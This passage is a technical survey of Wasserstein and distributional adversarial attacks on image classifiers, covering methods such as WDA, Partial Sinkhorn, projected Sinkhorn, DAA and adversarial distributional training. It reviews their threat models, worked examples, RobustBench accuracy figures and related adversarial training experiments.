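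When the attack maximizes the number of errors, only the nearest error found for each input matters, and the program becomes the knapsack problem with estimated distances. Suppose the four inputs are at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from misclassification, with $\varepsilon=1$ under $W_2$, and the search finds errors at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 for the first three and none for the last. Flipping the first three uses 0.785 of the budget, and the remaining 0.215 goes unused. The estimated adversarial accuracy is 25%, whereas the true value is about 21.5%. If the candidates are valid inputs, a poor search can only make a network look more robust than it is.

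### Why $N+1$ destinations are enough

The program may have many candidates per picture, but some best plan uses at most $N+1$ candidates in total. Suppose a plan splits the probability of picture A between two candidates and does the same for picture B. The attacker can shift a little of A's probability to its more distant candidate and offset this by shifting some of B's to its nearer one, or do the reverse. Either way, the total budget used stays the same. Since the objective is linear, at least one of these shifts does not reduce the number of errors. The attacker continues in that direction until one of the four weights reaches zero, which removes one of the splits.

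If two candidates for the same picture use the same amount of the budget, the attacker can move all their weight to the one with the higher loss. A similar shift reduces any picture with three candidates to two. When no further shift is possible, at most one picture has two destinations and the other $N-1$ have one each, for a total of at most $N+1$. Gao and Kleywegt's worst-case distribution has the same form, but its destinations can be anywhere in the input space, not just on a list of candidates.

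In the earlier version, Le and colleagues built WDA's distributions on $2N$ points, the originals and one altered copy of each. They argued that an attack that keeps only $N$ points, as Wasserstein PGD does, is in effect pointwise. But the extra points cannot explain a large gain for WDA, because forbidding splits weakens the best attacker by less than 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 pictures.

The simplest attack in that version moves half of every picture's probability and leaves the other half in place, which lets the altered copies move up to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ under $W_2$. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 84.59% to 63.86%, while Wasserstein PGD reduced it to 46.58%. The attack could not have reduced accuracy below 42.3%, because half the probability of every correctly classified picture stays in place and is still classified correctly. A variant that chose the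 share to move for each picture according to its estimated distance reduced accuracy to 27.38%. Both variants use the same $2N$-point form, so the improvement came from choosing which pictures to move.

### Results on 18 networks

In the latest version of the paper, Le and colleagues test 18 RobustBench networks in the $l_\infty$ norm, at 8/255 for ten CIFAR-10 networks and four CIFAR-100 networks and at 4/255 for four ImageNet networks. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has no defence, and every attack reduces its accuracy to 0% or nearly 0%. They ran the linear program on candidates from five searches: their own, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, the minimum-margin attack (designed to shrink the true label's lead) and Wasserstein PGD with the rectified DLR loss. For $p=2$ they also report results for Wasserstein PGD as its inventors used it.

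The table gives the $p=2$ accuracies of the three ResNet-18 networks in the collection, in per cent.

| Data and radius | No attack | Wasserstein PGD | WDA with Wasserstein PGD's points | WDA with its own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59 | 46.71 | 31.42 | 25.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45 | 14.52 | 8.14 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92 | 15.26 | 8.29 | 2.65 |

The second stage lowered the networks' average accuracy under Wasserstein PGD from 45.6% to 33.6% on CIFAR-10, from 23.2% to 14.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.1% to 25.1% on ImageNet. WDA's own search lowered the CIFAR-10 average further, to 29.5%, and for $p=2$ it left the lowest accuracy on every defended network.

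The linear program is not the only cause of the first of these drops. Le and colleagues ran each rival search twice, with budgets of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, and bisected the results, so the second stage had more and closer candidates than the original attack had produced. Still, most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 required no new search method.

Most of the attack's errors on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 come from pictures that move only slightly further than the pointwise model would allow, although a $W_2$ budget also allows the attack to replace some pictures altogether. The $W_2$ attack lowers accuracy to 25.19% by flipping 59.4% of the probability, so the root mean square distance of the flipped part is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.594}$, which is $1.3\varepsilon$ or about 10/255. Under $W_1$, accuracy falls to 12.89% and the average distance of the flipped part is at most $1.4\varepsilon$.

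For $p=1$, WDA's own search gave the lowest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 (18.0%, against 21.7% with points from Wasserstein PGD) and on ImageNet (8.8%, against 11.4% with the minimum-margin attack). Other searches gave lower accuracy on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks and on the ImageNet ResNet-18. The minimum-margin attack was best on two of the CIFAR-100 networks, with 1.86% against 2.29% for WDA's own search on one and 1.69% against 2.90% on the other. Points from Wasserstein PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on both the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, while WDA's own search left 1.30% on the ImageNet one.

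The search's limited reach probably explains that last result. When the budget runs out before the attacker has flipped every picture with a known error, the attacker would not have used errors beyond $4\varepsilon$ even if the search had found them. Against a weak network under $W_1$, the attacker can run out of known errors first, and the remaining accuracy is then the share of pictures for which the search found no error. Wasserstein PGD with a budget of $4\varepsilon$ may move individual pictures further than $4\varepsilon$, so it can reach errors that the 16-step walk cannot.

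For $p=\infty$, AutoAttack is stronger than WDA's own search. On seven defended CIFAR-10 networks for which Le and colleagues published both figures over the two versions, average accuracy was 67.2% under AutoAttack and 70.6% under WDA's search. The minimum-margin attack, at 67.6%, was also stronger than WDA's search. AutoAttack's lead is expected because it searches only for errors within $\varepsilon$.

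WDA's own search took 73 minutes on the largest CIFAR-10 network, compared with 197 for Wasserstein PGD and 93 for the minimum-margin attack. On the largest ImageNet network, however, it took 110 minutes, while the minimum-margin attack took 40.

### Pixel range and the rival searches

Two features of the experiments might favour WDA's search. First, Le and colleagues define the input space as all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Auto-PGD and Wasserstein PGD both clip colour values to between 0 and 1, but no such step appears in the pseudocode of WDA's search or in the appendix on the experiments. If the code also lacks one, some of the errors are not valid images, and the accuracies are lower than a real attacker could achieve.

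Clipping the errors that the search has found and counting how many are still errors would take little computation. Clipping never moves a colour value further from the original, because the original values are all in range. The drop from 31.42% to 25.19% depends on the result of this check, but the earlier drop from 46.71% to 31.42% does not. The earlier drop uses Wasserstein PGD's pictures, and bisection cannot take them out of range because any point on the straight line between two valid pictures is also valid.

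The second feature is the choice of budgets for the rival attacks. A maximum of $4\varepsilon$ gives the pointwise attacks the same reach as WDA's 16 steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but nothing keeps these attacks near the original picture. Suppose a picture's nearest error is at $1.5\varepsilon$. The run at $\varepsilon$ fails, and the run at $4\varepsilon$ ends deep inside another class. Bisection along the line to that point might meet the boundary at $2.5\varepsilon$, in which case flipping the picture uses 2.8 times as much budget as necessary under $W_2$. A run at $2\varepsilon$ might well have found the closer error.

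Le and colleagues tried no other budgets for the competing attacks. They also left out DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Fast Minimum-Norm attack as first stages, although these minimum-norm attacks estimate the quantity that the second stage needs. The results therefore show that the new search does better than fixed-radius attacks run at two radii, but not that it is the best available source of candidates. An attacker could also combine several searches, since the linear program accepts candidates from any number of them at once.

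### How far off the earlier estimates were

The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and its threat model were the same in every $p=2$ test, so the fall in accuracy from 46.71% to 25.19% is due only to better attacks. If the new candidates are valid images, Wasserstein PGD's accuracy figures for the ten CIFAR-10 networks were too high by at least 16 percentage points on average.

The gap between the two threat models was therefore much larger than it had seemed. AutoAttack, which is pointwise, leaves this ResNet-18 with 55.5% accuracy at the same radius. Under $W_2$, Wasserstein PGD lowers accuracy by about 9 points more than that, and the better attack by about 30. For the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the upper bound on accuracy falls from 58.72% to 42.57% under $W_2$. Under $W_1$ it is 28.53%, far below the 71.4% obtained by counting the budget left over after a pointwise attack.

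The Wasserstein PGD figures for the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks were too high by 11.6 to 24.9 points, and correcting them changes the networks' ranking. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 ranked fourth under Wasserstein PGD, 3.2 points behind a larger network from the same year, but with WDA's own search it ranks second, 2.4 points ahead of that network. A lead of a few points under Wasserstein PGD is therefore weak evidence that one network withstands distributional attacks better than another.

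The new ranking is not reliable either. On the same WideResNet-28-10 with $p=\infty$, accuracy was 72.13% under WDA's search and 63.89% under AutoAttack. The search therefore missed an error within $\varepsilon$ for at least 8.2% of the images, and the distances it supplied for $p=2$ were too long. On the ResNet-18, the gap is 3 points. The WDA figures remain upper bounds, and there is no matching lower bound for these networks to show how much further a better search could reduce them.

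### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, also try to keep a shared budget from going to pictures that are already misclassified. They keep the loss in the allocation and add a penalty, whereas WDA drops the loss.

Bertolace and colleagues give the attacker a $W_1$ budget and measure movement within a picture by the $l_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all its pixels. Each picture moves as a whole to one new picture. To make the problem suit fast transport algorithms, they also describe the change within each picture as a transport plan. They scale the picture so that its brightness adds up to 1, and let $M_{jk}$ be the amount of brightness that goes from pixel $j$ to pixel $k$. The row sums of $M$ give the old picture and the column sums give the new one. Each unit of brightness that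 changes pixel adds 2 to the plan's total, and brightness that stays put adds nothing. Turning a two-pixel picture $(0.6,0.4)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$ moves 0.1 units of brightness, so the total is 0.2, which is also the $l_1$ distance between the two pictures.

The penalty is $\lambda\sum M_{jk}\log M_{jk}$, which the attacker subtracts from the loss. It favours plans with high entropy, meaning plans that spread brightness over many destinations. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

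1. Replace the loss with its linear approximation at the current pictures, using the gradient $g_k$ at each pixel.
2. Solve the resulting transport problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows of each table to match the original picture and adjusting a common price $\gamma$ until the total cost fits the budget. The column sums are the new pictures.

Sinkhorn's standard algorithm rescales both rows and columns to fixed totals. Here the columns are free, because the attacker is choosing the new picture, and hence the name "partial". With $c_{jk}$ for the cost of moving a unit of brightness from $j$ to $k$, the solution in the second step has the form

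$$M_{jk}=x_j\,\frac{\exp(g_k/\lambda-\gamma c_{jk})}{\sum_l\exp(g_l/\lambda-\gamma c_{jl})}.$$

This is a softmax. Brightness flows towards the pixels where it raises the loss most, but a large $\lambda$ makes the flow less sensitive to the gradient.

The penalty spreads the budget more evenly across pictures, which leaves more for those that can still become errors. In a small example, two pictures each have two pixels, with all the brightness on the first pixel. Moving brightness to the second pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3 in the first picture, which the classifier already gets wrong, and at a rate of 1 in the other, which it gets right. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1.5$, the attack moves 50% of the brightness in the misclassified picture and 12% in the correctly classified one. With the same budget and $\lambda=0.1$, it moves 62% in the misclassified picture and almost none in the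 other. The penalty does not identify which pictures can still become errors, and even with $\lambda=1$ the misclassified picture receives about four times as much as the other, whereas the rectified DLR loss and WDA give it none.

Bertolace and colleagues prove that the limit of any convergent subsequence of the algorithm's iterates satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the penalised problem, though it may not be the best attack. The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the input. A convex function never lies below its linear approximation, so an attack that improves the approximation improves the real objective by at least as much. Logistic loss on a linear classifier is convex. The loss of a deep network is not, because it rises and falls along most directions, so the guarantee does not apply. The algorithm could still run on a deep network, but the published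 tests use only linear classifiers.

The first test uses 1,000 points in the plane from two linearly separable classes. Without the penalty, the attack pushes points that are already misclassified towards the edge of the permitted region, whereas with the penalty it moves points near the decision boundary just across it. Bertolace and colleagues show this in a pair of plots but do not report the number of errors.

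The second test uses linear classifiers for two pairs of MNIST digits, 0 against 1 and 3 against 8, and compares Partial Sinkhorn only with FGSM. For the same average $l_1$ change per picture, Partial Sinkhorn reduces accuracy more than FGSM, most clearly when the change is small. The two attacks perform about equally when it is large. Partial Sinkhorn needed an average of 7 rounds of linearisation and 56 of rescaling.

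FGSM is a weak baseline when perturbations are measured in $l_1$. It moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, which is ideal under an $l_\infty$ limit but wasteful under an $l_1$ limit. For a linear classifier with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, one unit of $l_1$ change lowers the true label's lead by 1.5 if FGSM spreads it over all four pixels, and by 3 if it all goes to the first pixel. An attack designed for the $l_1$ norm would therefore beat FGSM even if it gave every picture the same budget, and the experiment cannot separate that advantage from the benefit of sharing the budget across pictures.

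The true worst case under $W_1$ would have been a better baseline, and it can be computed for a linear classifier with two labels. One finds the exact $l_1$ distance to misclassification by changing the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the lead is gone. Solving the knapsack problem with these distances then gives the worst case. The difference between it and the attack's result would have shown how much the penalty and the linearisation weakened the attack.

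## Other attacks called "Wasserstein" or "distributional"

Partial Sinkhorn describes the change within an image as a movement of brightness, but all the images share one budget. Several other attacks called "Wasserstein" or "distributional" give each image its own budget, so they belong to the pointwise threat model. Classifying an attack requires knowing what it moves and whether the inputs share a budget.

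### Moving brightness within one picture

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat the brightness of a picture as the sand and its pixels as the places. They scale the brightness values so that they add up to 1. With $C_{ij}$ for the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, the distance between two pictures is

$$W(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j.$$

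A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, or a twentieth by two. This limit applies to each picture separately, so the threat is pointwise, with $W$ in place of a norm. Wong and colleagues note that Sinha and colleagues perturb the data distribution, whereas their own attack perturbs each example. One could also use $W$ as the distance between pictures inside a $W_p$ ball of data sets, which would give Wong and colleagues' threat model again when $p=\infty$.

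The new distance permits different changes from $l_\infty$. Shifting a white shape on a black background by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full range, which is the largest possible $l_\infty$ change, but moves no brightness further than one pixel. Making the whole picture slightly greyer is a small $l_\infty$ change, but it may require moving brightness across half the picture. A radius of 0.1 is still too small to allow shifting a whole picture by one pixel, which is a distance of 1 if no brightness leaves the frame.

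The attack is PGD with a new projection. A gradient step produces some picture $w$, and the attacker needs the picture in the ball that is closest to $w$. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, the exact problem has about a million unknowns. Wong and colleagues instead solve

$$\min_{z,\Pi}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij},$$

where $\Pi$ must carry the original $x$ to $z$ at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The second term gives the best plan the form $\Pi_{ij}=a_ie^{-\psi C_{ij}}b_j$, which leaves one factor to find for each row, one for each column and a single price $\psi$ for distance. The projected Sinkhorn algorithm repeats three updates:

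1. Rescale the rows so that they add up to the original picture.
2. Rescale the columns so that they add up to the new picture $z$, which depends on $w$ and on the column factors.
3. Adjust $\psi$ to bring the total cost closer to $\varepsilon$.

Each round of the projection requires much less computation if brightness can move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, the projection takes about 30 to 40 rounds.

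At a radius of 0.1, this attack reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network provably robust to $l_\infty$ perturbations of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%. Training on images generated by the attack produced a network with 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack.

### Dimmed pictures at distance zero

Scaling every picture so that its pixels sum to 1 discards its overall brightness. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) exploited this by dividing every pixel by 30. The dimmed and original pictures are identical after scaling, so the distance between them is zero, but the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed test set. This flaw in the definition of the threat does not invalidate the 3% result, because Wong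 and colleagues' algorithm restores each picture's original total brightness.

The algorithm also clips any values above 1 in the projected picture back to 1, which removes brightness and can push the picture out of the ball. This rarely mattered for the original attack, which often used less than half its budget. Hu and colleagues found that with stronger attacks, the clipped pictures exceeded the budget by 50% on average.

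Their corrected ball contains only images with the same total brightness as the original, pixel values between 0 and 1, and a Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from the original. The projection now enforces the upper limit on each pixel directly, so no clipping is necessary. They also made the gradient step larger and kept the relative sizes of the gradient's entries instead of only their signs. At a radius of 200 divided by the number of pixels (about 0.26 for MNIST), Wong and colleagues' MNIST network had 91% accuracy under the old attack and 8% under the new one. Their CIFAR-10 network had 81% and 9%. Larger steps without the other changes reduced accuracy to 69% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10.

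One reason to measure how brightness moves between images is that small translations, rotations and blurs are large changes in an $l_p$ norm. But training against the stronger attack rarely improved accuracy on images changed in these ways. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on mildly blurred images from 35.1% to 69.5%, but lowered accuracy on images shifted by a fifth of their width from 93.6% to 81.7%.

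### Exact projections and later work

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the original attack's weakness to the entropy term. They generated two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The projected image should have been exactly 0.5 away, but projected Sinkhorn put it between 0.27 and 0.44 away, depending on the strength of the term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm still pulled it inwards. An attack that takes small steps is therefore repeatedly pulled back towards the original image.

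Wu and colleagues address this by searching over transport plans instead of pictures. For a given penalty per unit of distance, the attacker can project each row of the plan separately, and bisection finds the penalty that keeps the whole plan within the allowed radius. At a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the one Wong and colleagues used, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4%. Projected Sinkhorn reduced it to 85.7% with its original settings and 65.6% with the best settings that worked. Wu and colleagues also produced the first Wasserstein adversarial examples for ImageNet, where accuracy on 100 pictures fell to 7% at the same radius. The figures for the new attack include a final correction that returns every picture to the valid brightness range while keeping it within the radius. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct projected Sinkhorn's pictures, so its figures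 may overstate its strength. The correction matters most on MNIST, which has many white pixels. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy there was 42.6% without the correction and 63.4% with it.

The exact projection also changed how the perturbations looked. Wong and colleagues had observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture. Wu and colleagues reproduced this by strengthening the entropy term. With a weak term or none, the attack moved only a few pixels, so the resemblance to the picture's shapes was largely a by-product of the approximation.

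Proving that a network resists these attacks is difficult. Many certification methods track the range of values each pixel can take. Moving a little brightness a short distance can push any one pixel to an extreme, by emptying it or filling it from its neighbours, so the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided this by smoothing with noise and gave the first certified defence designed for this threat. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an attack that adjusts flows of brightness and skips the Sinkhorn projection. In initial experiments it was about 160 times faster than the attack of Wong and colleagues, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large.

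*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the idea to individual time series and finds that smoothing gives only limited protection there. Its attack, Wasserstein PGD, has the same name as the attack by Bai and colleagues that shares a budget across inputs, but the two attacks solve different problems.

### Moving pictures together under separate limits

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, start from a problem in which the whole data distribution moves. They look for a distribution $\mu$ within a fixed $W_2$ distance of a reference distribution $p$ that maximises

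$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[L]+c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is proportional to $e^{-L}$ and so favours inputs with a low loss. They represent $\mu$ by a batch of $M$ pictures, usually 100 to 200, and update them together. In one of the two versions of the distributionally adversarial attack (DAA), a step is

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\Big\{\nabla L(x_i)+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^M\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\}\Big).$$

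The kernel $K(x_i,x_j)=\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/h)$ is close to 1 for similar pictures and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term in square brackets adds the loss gradients of similar pictures, and the second pushes $x_i$ away from the others. With $c=0$ or a batch of one, the attack is PGD.

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each picture separately to within $\varepsilon$ of its original in the $l_\infty$ norm. No $W_2$ budget remains, so the threat model is pointwise. Moving the pictures jointly cannot bring more errors within reach, but it may help the search find them. The extra terms change a pixel's step only where they outweigh that pixel's own gradient. Zheng and colleagues choose $h$ so that the kernel equals $1/M$ at the median distance between pictures. For a batch of 200, that kernel value is only 0.005.

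The update also does not quite follow from the objective. The KL term includes minus the entropy of $\mu$, so increasing the KL term should pull the pictures together, but the published formula pushes them apart. The experiments therefore support the update as a search heuristic, but not the distributional objective behind it. The table gives percentage accuracies on adversarially trained networks, with cross-entropy as the loss.

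| Data and $l_\infty$ limit | Runs | PGD | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 89.49 | 88.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54 | 65.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09 | 44.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 14.59 | 14.43 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. DAA gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that a batch of test pictures represents such varied data poorly. On ImageNet, DAA reduced accuracy to 16.43%, while the comparison attack reduced it to about 70%. The comparison attack took only one step, however, so the difference is weak evidence about the benefit of moving pictures together.

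The MNIST network comes from *mnist challenge*, a public contest that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up for attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3. DAA took first place in August 2018 by lowering the network's accuracy to 88.79%, 0.06 points below the result of a May attack that pushed each picture towards a chosen wrong label. Combining several settings of DAA lowered accuracy to 88.56%, the figure in the abstract of the published version (2019), and an adaptive variant lowered it to 88.06%. The contest closed in 2022 with a best result of 88.00%. Square Attack, which perturbs each picture separately, had reached 88.25%.

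### A distribution of perturbations around one picture

In adversarial distributional training, the distribution describes the possible perturbations of a single picture. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the attacker choose a probability distribution $q_i$ for each picture $x_i$, with every perturbation $\delta$ inside the usual $l_\infty$ limit. The attacker solves

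$$\max_{q_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big].$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. The training then becomes ordinary adversarial training.

To prevent the collapse, Dong and colleagues add $\lambda H(q_i)$ to the objective, where $H(q_i)=-\mathbb{E}[\log q_i(\delta)]$ is the entropy, which grows as the probability spreads out. If the attacker could choose any distribution, the best one would be proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. Suppose there are three possible perturbations, with losses of 1, 2 and 2.1. Without the entropy term, all the probability goes to the third. With $\lambda=0.1$, the probabilities are about 0%, 27% and 73%, and with $\lambda=1$ they are about 15%, 40% and 45%. The average loss with $\lambda=1$ is 1.90, so the spread distribution is a weaker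 attack than the single worst point, which has a loss of 2.1, but it exposes the network to several bad perturbations during training.

Dong and colleagues restrict the distribution to a form that they can optimise. The simplest version draws a Gaussian vector $u$ and sets $\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, which keeps every entry within the limit. Gradient ascent then adjusts the mean and standard deviation for each pixel. This is slow, so a second version trains a network to predict the means and standard deviations from the picture. A third trains a network to turn the picture and random noise directly into a perturbation.

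Perturbations drawn from the learned distributions were more varied than those from PGD with random restarts, with an average $l_2$ distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56, but they were about as damaging. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD and between 49.97% and 50.46% under the three distributional attacks.

The benefit appeared in training. PGD training gave 48.3% accuracy at 8/255, and the three new versions gave between 49.8% and 50.6%, counting a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every white-box attack in the test. The gain was smaller over a better baseline that used early stopping. Under 100-step PGD, that baseline reached 54.2% and the best new version reached 55.0%. More entropy generally improved robustness, but too much reduced it. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap,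 Joshi and colleagues, 2020) likewise trains on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training picture.

In their 2025 paper on training, Bai and colleagues call Dong and colleagues' adversarial distributional training conceptually close to their own method, and say the key difference is that theirs uses Wasserstein distances instead of entropy. The budget is a more basic difference, because Dong and colleagues give every image its own limit and state that their method does not model changes in the data distribution. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), by contrast, describes an attack that moves the data distribution as a whole within a $W_2$ limit.

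### The attack families

| Family | What moves | Limit | Representative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-radius | Each picture | Separate $l_r$ limit | PGD, AutoAttack |
| Minimum-norm | Each picture | None; the attack minimises the distance | Carlini-Wagner, FAB |
| Image-space Wasserstein | Brightness between the pixels of one picture | Separate Wasserstein limit | Projected Sinkhorn (Wong and colleagues) |
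| Joint update | A batch of pictures | Separate $l_\infty$ limit | DAA (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Learned perturbations | Probability over changes to one picture | Separate $l_\infty$ limit | Adversarial distributional training (Dong and colleagues) |
| Penalised transport | Data distribution | Price on distance, no fixed budget | Sinha and colleagues |
| Shared-budget gradient | Whole pictures | Shared $W_p$ budget, $p>1$ | Wasserstein PGD (Bai and colleagues) |
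| Search and allocation | Probability from pictures to candidate errors | Shared $W_p$ budget | WDA (Le and colleagues) |
| Entropy-penalised allocation | Whole pictures, through the brightness within each | Shared $W_1$ budget | Partial Sinkhorn |
| Flow-based | Data distribution | Shared $W_2$ budget | *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* |

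## Training experiments: does robustness to one threat carry over to the other?

Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case expected loss under either the pointwise or the distributional threat model. For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm attacks the current network, then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on them. If the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient at the altered pictures is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. With a weaker attack, the two gradients differ, and the network may become robust only to that attack.

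For any one network, a low worst-case loss over the $W_2$ ball guarantees a low loss under pointwise attacks with the same $\varepsilon$. But a network trained on pointwise attacks can still have a lower pointwise loss than one trained against $W_2$ attacks, because $W_2$ training may lower the distributional loss by allowing a higher pointwise loss.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and others introduced in 2019, separates accuracy on clean pictures from stability under attack:

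$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence compares the class probabilities for the altered picture with those for the original. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises any change in the output, even if the network misclassified the original.

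Suppose a network with two classes gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 on the altered one. Both predictions are correct. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31, so with $\beta=6$, a common setting for CIFAR-10, the total loss is 1.97. Nearly all of it comes from the divergence term. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over clean accuracy.

### Early experiments on MNIST

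Staib and Jegelka trained small networks on MNIST against a $W_2$ attacker with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. Their algorithm stores a budget for every training picture, initially 0.1. For each batch, the attacker pools the pictures' budgets, redistributes them and stores the distance each picture moved as its new budget. If a batch has two pictures with initial budgets of 0.1 and gradient sizes of 3 and 1, a one-step attack moves them by 0.134 and 0.045. The squares of these distances add up to 0.02, the same as the squares of the initial budgets. Budget can pass only between pictures in the same batch, and training with batches of 128 was less stable than with larger ones.

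Staib and Jegelka tested the networks with iterated FGSM, a pointwise attack, at radii up to 0.2. Ordinary training did worst and training with iterated FGSM did best. Training against a 15-step $W_2$ attack did better than training against a one-step version, but only about as well as one-step pointwise training. The results were similar when the test attack used the $l_2$ norm. They suggest that the $W_2$ attacks may not have found the worst case, or that training to resist a stronger attacker may have left the networks with higher loss under pointwise attacks. They did not test the networks with a distributional attack, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

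As $p$ increased from 2 to 7, the stored budgets clustered around 0.1 and the test errors approached those of one-step pointwise training, as the theory predicts.

Sinha and colleagues got a better result for distributional training on the same data. They trained one network against an attacker that incurs a fixed penalty per unit of squared $l_2$ distance, and three against pointwise attacks with a radius equal to the root mean square distance that the penalised attacker had moved the pictures. All the networks, including an ordinarily trained one, had at least 99% clean accuracy. The network trained against the penalised attacker made the fewest errors under pointwise PGD in both the $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norms.

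That advantage depended on the budget. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty on perturbations, which allows larger ones in training, the differences between methods shrank. Their networks did better than networks trained on large $l_\infty$ attacks on clean images and against small attacks, but worse against large ones. This may explain why their method lagged behind pointwise training in the experiments of Staib and Jegelka, who used a penalty of 0.001 instead of about 0.37.

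Sinha and colleagues also ran the penalised attack on the test set. At almost every penalty weight, it changed the images least when attacking the network from penalised training, and the average squared distances differed between training methods by orders of magnitude. This indicates small gradients near the test images, but not necessarily high accuracy under attack, because dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than one also shrinks its gradients without changing any predictions. They measured test error under a fixed penalised attack only for networks trained with their own method at different penalty weights.

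Their last experiment tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed the physics instead of attacking the controller. With a pole twice as heavy, the robustly trained controller lasted an average of 334 steps out of a possible 400, compared with 150 for the ordinary one. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 398.5 and 190.

### A soft limit in place of a hard one

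Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, extended the distributional formulation to losses that compare an altered picture with its original. This brings TRADES and several related methods into the same framework. Their training replaces the hard limit on each picture with a cost that rises steeply beyond $\varepsilon$. If $d$ is the distance moved, the cost is

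$$\hat c(d)=\begin{cases}d&\text{if }d<\varepsilon,\\ \varepsilon+(d-\varepsilon)/\tau&\text{if }d\ge\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the hard limit again. The attacker maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the cost. During training, the learner raises $\lambda$ if the average cost in a batch exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers it if the average is below $\varepsilon$. The images are linked because they all share the same $\lambda$.

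In practice, the attack stayed close to a pointwise one. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, about 78% of pixels had moved further than $\varepsilon$, but none further than $1.1\varepsilon$. An attacker making full use of a shared budget would have moved some images much further and left others unchanged.

The table shows accuracies in per cent for a large network on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack. AWP is a training method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images.

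| Training method | Clean, hard limit | Clean, soft limit | AutoAttack, hard limit | AutoAttack, soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.93 | 84.60 | 52.12 | 52.98 |
| TRADES | 85.70 | 84.93 | 53.82 | 54.45 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 85.51 | 53.91 | 54.40 |

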